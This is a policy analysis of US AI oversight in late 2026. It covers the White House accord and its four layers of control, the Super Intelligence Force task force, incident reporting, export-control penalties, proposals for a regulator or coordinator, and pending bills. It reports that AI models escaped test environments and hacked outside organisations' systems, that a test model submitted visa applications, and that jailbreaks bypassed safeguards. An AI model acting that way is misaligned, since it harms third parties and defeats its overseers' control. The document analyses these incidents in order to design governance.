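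Choosing foreign partners is the part of Glasswing that a company is least equipped to handle. Anthropic can judge whether an organisation runs important software and has competent security staff, but it knows much less about whether a foreign intelligence service has people inside. The earlier dispute over a South Korean company's access to Mythos shows that officials may object to a partner after Anthropic has let it in. Officials could have privately checked prospective partners before Anthropic gave them access, while leaving the technical selection to the company.

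Anthropic's restraint also did not bind other developers, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on the market. A company that is clearly ahead can delay the spread of a capability, but only until a competitor with a similar model sells it or publishes the weights.

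## The White House task force of October 2026

President Trump sought common promises from the leading AI developers, and six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who would coordinate federal work on AI.

The name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the official term covers any AI program an agency uses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns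 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. The six signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models as well as their own, did not sign.

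According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
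2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into other systems reflects the events of the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer addresses that kind of failure because an auditor could take a warning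 to directors who don't run the company.

The accord's four layers are much like those that listed companies use for their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The law requires those accounting arrangements. Auditors work to common accounting standards, a public board inspects the audit firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish false statements. The accord lacks this legal support. Each company can presumably choose and pay its own evaluator, and AI has no agreed standard for what counts as a working control.

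The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but creates none. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Unlike a legal duty, a moral commitment may lapse when the chief executive who made it leaves.

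The accord covers only part of the non-proliferation problem. Its first layer deals with the capabilities that governments most want to contain, and better monitoring could reveal them sooner. But the four layers concern how a company supervises its own models. They don't settle which customers should get a dangerous model, whether a company may publish the model's weights, or how well it must guard them against theft. They also don't require a company to tell the government what it finds.

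### Who leads the task force and who is missing

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He formerly chaired the SEC and had been in the intelligence post for only about two months when Trump named him chair. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

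| Official | Part in the task force | Relevant powers of the official's own office |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Chair; jointly runs a working group on the accord | Coordinates the intelligence agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | One of the four leaders | Can act against deceptive claims and unlawful agreements between competitors |
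| Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer | Vice chair; handles relations with AI companies and incident reports | Negotiates with the department's AI suppliers |
| Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office | One of the four leaders | Oversees federal hiring rules |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Jointly runs the working group on the accord | Advises the President on cybersecurity |
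| The vice president and the secretaries of Defense and Treasury | Members | Defense buys AI and contains the NSA; Treasury runs sanctions |
| David Sacks | Member | None; former White House adviser |

Ferguson may be more useful than the FTC's small part in non-proliferation suggests. The accord calls for competitors to meet and agree on standards, and the FTC could tell them which discussions antitrust law allows. The FTC has also long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to do the same if a company advertised its four layers to customers without building them, which would give the accord some legal force.

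The Associated Press and Ruberry don't list the secretaries of Commerce, State or Energy among the task force's members. Their lists may be incomplete, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the White House lunch for technology executives on the day of the accord. But none of the three departments had an announced leadership role, although Commerce issues export licences and all three review them.

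The Energy Department's experience with nuclear weapons tests would be useful to a group that deals with dangerous capabilities. The State Department's absence matters because the break-ins by OpenAI's models affected institutions around the world, and a foreign government would normally expect to hear from American diplomats after an American model entered its systems.

In his announcement, Trump told the task force to coordinate the federal effort and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. According to published accounts, he didn't give it the power to make rules, refuse licences or impose fines. Its members can use the powers of their own offices. For anything else, they have to persuade another department to act or ask the President to instruct it.

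### The charter and the 120-day report

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group must report within 120 days of adopting it, by 12 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

At the same meeting, the members commissioned a second report, from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will examine three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

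The council does the research, the task force makes recommendations, and the departments remain responsible for enforcement. The June orders were criticised because they gave no agency a public duty to test models for biological risks. The council's study of biosecurity, its second subject, partly addresses this criticism because it can explain why such tests matter and who should run them. But the government would still need CAISI, the national laboratories or another technical body to test each new model.

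The task force had a quick schedule compared with the other programmes. It met 11 days after Trump announced it, whereas Commerce opened its AI export programme about six months late. But a meeting is easier to arrange quickly than a working programme, and in early December the task force was less than halfway to its deadline.

### Where companies report incidents

Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

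The warning makes the leaders' attitude clear, but not what a company must report or when. Suppose engineers find on a Friday evening that a model in testing has opened an account on an outside website, and they don't yet know whether it did anything else. If they report that night, they may give officials inaccurate information, but if they wait until Monday so they can study the logs, they may be guilty of delayed notification. A usable rule would specify which incidents count, how many hours a company has to report them, and whether it can send an incomplete first report and correct it later.

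The choice of recipient also affects what companies will report. CAISI has engineers who could examine a technical fault. Michael's office has more influence, but it also negotiates contracts with companies that would report to it. In aviation, by contrast, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report safety mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, so it gives up some punishments but learns about more near misses.

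AI incidents may justify a stricter approach than that. Unlike a pilot's near miss, which is over when the plane lands, a jailbreak can spread to thousands of users, so officials need a report they can act on immediately. The government could still separate the two jobs by having CAISI receive and analyse reports and pass serious cases to the task force. The people who test other companies' models would then also learn of new faults.

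In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen similarly suggests that the task force and the companies jointly write the notification procedures for major security incidents. Companies know what they can learn from their logs within an hour, and officials know what information they need to warn a power grid operator or an ally. Companies might argue for a narrow definition of "major", so the government should have the final say on that.

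### Export controls as a penalty

A White House official had already named export controls as one possible "stick" against companies that don't cooperate. In an interview on 16 October, the day after the charter meeting, Michael agreed that they were appropriate, Stan reports. He said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Referring to the restrictions on Anthropic in June, he said the administration could be counted on "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

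Neither Michael nor Clayton can impose the penalty Michael described. Commerce sends is-informed letters and issues export licences, and it had no announced seat on the task force. The members would have to persuade Lutnick or get Trump to overrule him. Such efforts have had mixed results. Commerce issued the November chip rule that Treasury and the National Security Council had helped to write, but it reportedly didn't act against suspected chip smugglers even after Trump sided against Lutnick.

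Export controls are also poorly suited to the offences in the leaders' warning, because they exist to keep technology from dangerous users. If a company fixes a jailbreak and reports it three days later, it has broken its promise to notify the government, but the model is no more dangerous in the hands of foreign users than it was before the jailbreak. Cutting those users off would punish the company's customers because it reported late. The case for controls is much stronger when a company leaves a serious fault unfixed and refuses to withdraw the model, which is how Michael describes Anthropic's conduct in June.

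The Justice Department has a related problem, because prosecutors can bring charges only if someone has broken a law. The accord creates no legal duty to report, so missing a deadline would not be an offence under it. A company could face serious penalties under existing law for lying to federal investigators, but might not for saying nothing for a week.

The threat could still work without anyone carrying it out. Anthropic lost both of its newest models for more than two weeks in June, and other developers can estimate what a similar interruption would cost them. But a company can't tell which failures would bring such a response, so it may report trivial matters to be safe, or consult lawyers before reporting anything.

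Michael was sceptical of AI companies that ask for regulation. He described them as asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't do it first. This is a common reason for having rules, even if it sounds contradictory. A developer may be willing to delay a model by a month for more tests only if its competitors must do the same, because otherwise they could use the month to take its customers. The accord relies on six companies accepting that risk voluntarily.

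### Who would write the standards

The administration's policy on overseeing the AI industry changed quickly. About a week before the signing, Trump said of the industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice." By early October, the task force was promising to let the industry lead on safety while officials studied how adversaries misuse AI and helped shape the standards.

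Nguyen expects Clayton to let the six signatories form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Clayton knows the model from his time at the SEC, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA has thousands of members and a board that includes public representatives.

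A voluntary body of six AI companies would have less power over its members than FINRA has. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so expelling a firm can put it out of business, but a developer could leave the AI body and keep selling its models. FINRA's size also makes it harder for any one firm to dominate, whereas each of the six signatories would have a large say in rules about its own products.

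Nguyen anticipates the second problem, arguing that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who measures it. He would add other members, including banks and health companies that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or appeal to an official the task force appoints. Sandia National Laboratories or the Software Engineering Institute would raise the security agencies' concerns, such as whether a model can work out classified information from public sources. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would have a forum to comment.

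These additions would improve the standards but wouldn't make companies follow them. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the industry body needs support from an executive order or a statute. The task force's February report is the obvious place to answer that question.

### Speed and permanence

The best argument for a small group near the President is that existing procedures often fail when a problem involves several departments. In June, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without a formal review by State, Defense or Energy. In the chip cases, cabinet secretaries disagreed for months over companies they suspected of smuggling. A chair with direct access to Trump and Wiles could get such a dispute decided within days.

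If a jailbreak let strangers use a model to attack hospitals, Michael would receive the company's report, and Clayton could ask the intelligence agencies the same day whether a foreign government was involved. Treasury could warn banks that attackers might try the same method on them. But if the officials wanted to cut off foreign users, Commerce would have to send the letter, and State would have to deal with any hospitals in allied countries that relied on the model for defence. The group would be faster if it already included both departments.

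The task force also has few resources for this work. Congress didn't create it or give it a budget, and its four leaders each have another full-time job. They can borrow staff from other agencies, but those agencies can take them back. CAISI's budget is small, but it has engineers whose main work is testing models. Kupor could help the government hire more such engineers, which would probably improve incident response more than adding another senior member to the task force.

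Arrangements that depend on a president's signature can end as easily as they are created. Biden's NSM-25 gave several agencies detailed testing duties in October 2024, and Trump rescinded it less than 20 months later. A new president, or a new chief of staff with other priorities, could let the Super Intelligence Force lapse without announcing it.

Some presidential arrangements outlast the president who made them. President Clinton's 1995 order on export licences still governs how four departments settle their disputes, partly because it gave each of them a role and a timetable that didn't depend on who held office. The task force that Commerce set up in November 2024 to coordinate AI testing also survived a change of president and gained members. In October the leaders assigned incident reporting to Michael, but a reporting system could last in the same way if the February report assigned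 it to a permanent office with written deadlines.

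## Proposals to put one body in charge

The task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 brings departments together but can't overrule them. Others have proposed giving clearer responsibility to a new regulator that licenses frontier models, a lead agency for each type of danger, or a White House coordinator who has no department to run. All three ideas are older than the task force, and in 2007 Congress passed a law establishing a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

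### A new regulator: the Gladstone plan

The State Department commissioned the best-known plan for a regulator from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) based the plan, *Defense in Depth*, on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, AI laboratories and safety organisations. They worried that someone might use an advanced model as a weapon, or that its developer might lose control of it. The department received the plan for review, but its views are Gladstone's own.

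The plan begins with interim safeguards that the executive branch could introduce within one to three years. A new AI Observatory would follow technical developments, and an interagency task force would oversee a first set of mandatory safety rules for developers. Export controls would slow the spread of chips and other parts of the supply chain. Meanwhile, agencies would train staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans. The government would also pay for safety research and standards.

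From about the fourth year, Congress would replace the interim rules with permanent ones. It would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and to license the development and use of frontier models. A new liability law would determine who pays damages or faces prosecution when a model causes serious harm. The law could also define emergency powers for incidents that move too fast for ordinary procedure.

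The last step would extend the rules abroad. An International AI Agency would check that countries followed them, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply chain. Diplomacy would start early because other countries would need time to agree.

Harris and colleagues' summary divides these tasks among the executive branch, Congress and diplomats, but doesn't give each department its own role. It also lets existing offices take on work that the plan gives to new ones. This makes the plan more adaptable, but leaves open which department would lead until there is a regulator: Commerce, Defense or Energy.

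The plan measures safety by "breakout time", the time an outsider would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. Harris and colleagues gave the example of rules that would keep anyone from training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in less than 18 months. Suppose a group has just enough chips to do it in 18 months. If better methods halve the computing power required, the group needs only nine months, and the regulator would have to halve the group's chips to restore the margin. The GPT-4 example is now obsolete because anyone can download a better model. Under the plan, regulators would update their thresholds, but the example shows how often they would have to.

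If the government had adopted the plan in 2024, the licensing agency would not have existed by June 2026, because the plan's timetable put its creation in 2028 or later. The interim task force could have reviewed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the launch, so Commerce might not have been the only department to assess the danger before it restricted the model. A working regulator could have ordered Anthropic to repair the model without cutting off every foreign user.

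The plan's summary gives no budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, spends close to $1 billion a year and recovers most of it in fees. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, but it would compete with them for engineers. It would also delay developers' releases, and Harris and colleagues conceded that excessive regulation could harm innovation.

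Critics of such an agency expect the industry to capture it, or the party in power to use it against companies it dislikes. Rasser, who proposed a similar agency in July 2026, replied that the system is already open to capture. In June, one company's unverified claim about another's product led the government to take that product off the market. He wants the agency to have safeguards against industry influence, enough money to do its own work, and the same procedure for every developer. Allied governments could eventually recognise its reviews, so that a model would not need a separate review in each country.

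Rasser's reply is persuasive about June, when officials had no agreed procedure that could protect them from either company's influence. It is a weaker argument for a new agency, because Congress could instead require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, by law to examine such claims and publish its reasons. That would be quicker than building a regulator, but CAISI would need more independence from Commerce and the White House than it has now.

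### A lead agency for each type of danger

Another design from 2024, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, keeps the existing agencies and assigns each one a danger to handle. Dual-use capabilities can do both good and harm, such as finding flaws in software. The design adapts a cybersecurity practice in which someone who discovers a flaw warns those who can fix it before the public hears about it. Its designers interviewed 66 experts and found that nobody in government had the job of receiving such warnings about AI.

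Under one proposal, anyone who discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a single coordinating office, whether they are the developer, an outside tester or a whistleblowing employee. The office sorts the reports and sends each serious one to a working group of agencies that can respond.

The designers considered four agencies to host the coordinator but didn't choose among them. BIS, the export-control bureau, already received reports on powerful models under President Biden's AI order. The AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, had technical staff, and companies might be more open with it because it had no power to punish them. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had experience sharing warnings with private companies. The Energy Department could offer its laboratories and classified test facilities.

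They did propose a tentative leader for each working group:

| Danger | Proposed lead | Other offices in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Health and Human Services | Its disease-control, research and vaccine agencies; Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction; State's non-proliferation bureau; BIS; the Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Chemical weapons | Homeland Security | State's non-proliferation bureau; BIS; Energy; the Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
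| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy, through the NNSA | Homeland Security's weapons office; State's non-proliferation bureau; BIS |
| Hacking | CISA | Energy's and Treasury's cybersecurity offices |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA | The election and consumer-protection commissions; an FBI task force on foreign influence; State's Global Engagement Center |
| Models that act beyond human control | The coordinator | Two Treasury offices |

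The AI Safety Institute, CISA's infrastructure staff, the Justice Department, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation would support every group.

A list of particular offices can go out of date quickly. State's Global Engagement Center and the FBI task force had both closed by early 2025. A law that gave these jobs to departments rather than particular offices would last longer, because a department could reassign the work when it reorganised.

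A hypothetical case shows how a report would move through the system. A company called Alder Models tests an unreleased model and finds that the model can design harmful biological material that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss.

Alder fills in a standard form that identifies the model and lists the tests Alder ran, the results, the safeguards in place and the computing power used in training. The form leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets. The designers wanted a legal deadline for reporting but didn't set one. A 2022 law allows 72 hours to report attacks on critical infrastructure. With the same limit, Alder would have to report by Thursday.

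The coordinator's staff confirm that the danger is biological and decide how urgent it is. The designers suggested borrowing CISA's scale for software flaws, which runs from "track" to "act". The staff choose "act" and send the report to the whole biological group in one message, so Alder doesn't have to find the right official in each department.

Health and Human Services then leads the response. A Defense Department laboratory checks whether the designs would work, because a model can produce designs that look plausible but don't work. The State Department considers which allies to warn, and BIS considers whether the model needs export controls. Health officials ask DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous functions as well as known sequences, and the vaccine agency tries using the model to develop treatments. Alder postpones the release or limits it to verified research institutions.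 If hundreds of people could die, the coordinator also alerts the President and the National Security Council.

Alder's decision to hold back the model is still voluntary. Health and Human Services can ask for a delay but has no clear power to order one, and BIS could restrict only exports and foreign users. So the system would improve research and recommendations much more than enforcement.

In June 2026, the proposed system would have given Amazon's researchers a place to send their report, so their chief executive would not have needed to raise it with the Treasury Secretary. CISA would have led the assessment, with help from CAISI, Energy and Treasury. The case doesn't fit the design perfectly, because Amazon had found a way around a model's safeguards rather than a new capability, but the proposal acknowledges that the two overlap when a bypass unlocks something dangerous. The system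 might have produced a better technical assessment, but because BIS and State are not in the hacking group, it might still have left State out of the decision to cut off foreign users.

The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year, slightly less than Congress gives CAISI. Three-quarters would pay 15 staff, and most of the rest would pay for secure systems. This estimate doesn't cover the agencies' own experts and laboratories, which would do the more expensive work. The designers expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or roughly 7 to 67 per staff member.

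The system depends on companies volunteering information that could hurt them. A developer may fear that the government will leak its secrets or penalize it for what it reports. Testers may even face prosecution if a model works out nuclear secrets. The proposal would make reporting mandatory and protect those who report. The law would exempt trade secrets from public-records requests, shield whistleblowers and limit how officials could use the information.

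Having CISA lead on hacking also differs from current policy, under which the NSA director decides which models need special handling. In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives a political reason to prefer a civilian agency. He argues that once officials classify the important information, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't check this claim. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share power, and says the evaluators could become better at testing than the NSA.

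Leicht doesn't deny that the dangers are real. He expects the security agencies to gain influence in any case, so he argues for keeping a civilian body involved. The NSA could still supply classified tests to a group led by CISA, much as the NNSA supplies nuclear knowledge to Anthropic without running the company's safeguards.

### A coordinator without a department

A coordinator can also sit above the departments. In 2007 Congress created a White House office to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists, as part of a law carrying out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The office's head, whom the Senate had to confirm, would be the President's main adviser on the subject, write a national strategy, settle how departments worked together and oversee a combined budget for their programmes.

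No president is known to have nominated anyone for the post. In 2009 President Obama gave much of the work to Gary Samore, a member of his National Security Council staff. Samore didn't need Senate confirmation, and presidents of both parties usually resist letting such advisers testify to Congress. A president could therefore easily get coordination without an official who also answered to lawmakers.

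The problem Congress had wanted to solve remained. In late 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 21 programmes and offices working to stop nuclear smuggling abroad. They were spread across five agencies: the NNSA and the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Justice. Six of the programmes trained foreign border and customs officials. No agency had overall responsibility, and the GAO recommended that the National Security Council review the whole arrangement.

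The finding supports the case for a coordinator but doesn't prove that one would have removed the overlap. Each programme had its own budget and supporters in Congress, and a White House official can rarely close a programme alone. The budget power in the 2007 law might have helped, since departments listen more carefully to someone who can cut their budget requests. In AI non-proliferation in 2026, gaps are a bigger problem than overlap. Few agencies compete to test models for biological dangers, so a coordinator's first job would be to find one that will do it.

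Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed a unit of this kind for AI. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert the President's security advisers in an emergency. They also wanted the government to settle in advance which agency does what, rehearse its plans in regular drills, and staff at least one emergency hotline with people who understand AI. The hotline would help in one of their scenarios, where employees at a leading company see their new system becoming dangerous but don't know whom in government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

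Wasil and colleagues cited the precedent of the White House pandemic office, which prepares plans for biological threats and keeps the President informed. Congress created that office by law too, but by 2025 press reports described it as almost empty. That office and the 2007 post suggest that Congress can't make a president use a coordinator it has created.

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate policy on hacking, a role similar to that of an AI coordinator. Its holder, Sean Cairncross, is known to have joined the talks with Anthropic only after Commerce sent the company its letter. An AI coordinator might have brought State, Defense and Energy into the June discussions before the letter was sent, but only if Commerce had been required to consult the coordinator before acting.

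Offices like Cairncross's run on roughly $20 million a year, which gives an idea of the cost. The disclosure coordinator would need less than that, and a regulator would need far more.

Congress could make a vacancy in the coordinator's post harder to ignore. It could name an existing official to do the job until the Senate confirms someone, or require the coordinator's signature before an agency restricts a model for more than a few days. Requiring a signature for every restriction would slow the government in an emergency, but exempting short ones would let agencies act immediately. The current task force avoids the vacancy problem for now because Trump chose its leaders himself.

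### Bills that would name a decision-maker

None of the main AI oversight bills before Congress in late 2026 would adopt any of these designs in full. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to putting one department in charge of release decisions. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

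| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests or decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu and Moran | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Independent auditors review developers, which report incidents to the government | Introduced in July; sponsors revising it |
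| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat | Energy tests models, and developers must take part before release | Introduced in September 2025; not law |

The kill-switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security would consult Commerce and intelligence officials before giving an order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

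The bill's definitions leave large gaps. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The bypass that Amazon reported in June was different, because a person had persuaded the model to help. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

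Its size limits could exclude other models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if the computing power for its training would cost more than $100 million to rent from an American cloud provider. If a company sells access to the system, its revenue from that system must also have reached $500 million in the previous year for the bill to apply. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed, $100 million would pay for about 7 × 10^25 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, so some could fall below the training threshold. A new model also has no revenue from the previous year. Unless Homeland Security counted it as a version of an older system, the bill could leave it out during its first months, when officials know least about it.

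The Senate bill would give the Department of Energy a much stronger role, and the department's laboratories already hold the classified knowledge needed to test models for nuclear risks. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover many of the same Claude models.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would set requirements for AI developers that grow with the developer's size, including published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If an audit of Fable's safeguards had existed in June, officials could have compared it with Amazon's claim, but they would still not have known from it which department should act on the claim.

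The harder political question about the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. If California required an audit every year and the federal rule required one every two years, a federal ceiling would let a company follow only the federal rule, while a federal floor would leave California's stricter rule in force. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so developers would have one set of rules to follow. Lieu rejects a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed.

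The dispute predates the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier version by Obernolte and Trahan in June, when a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Leicht accepts that waiting might produce a better law but still wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon. He argues that late, hurried laws tend to give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did after the attacks of September 2001. That is a good reason to act before the next serious incident but a weaker reason to accept a ceiling on state laws, since Congress could pass the federal requirements first without restricting the states.

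Support in both parties hasn't yet produced votes. By mid-September the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week ten members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, urged House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots" (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

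Lieu wants the kill-switch bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That is unlikely, because the bill was still in its first committee in late November and the Senate would also have to pass it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The bills' prospects should improve in the new House, which Democrats will control after the November elections. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House, and he is already drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. But Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, so he may oppose a federal minimum standard that states can exceed. Unless two-thirds of each house would override him, the sponsors will need his agreement on which department decides and how much states may add to the federal rules.
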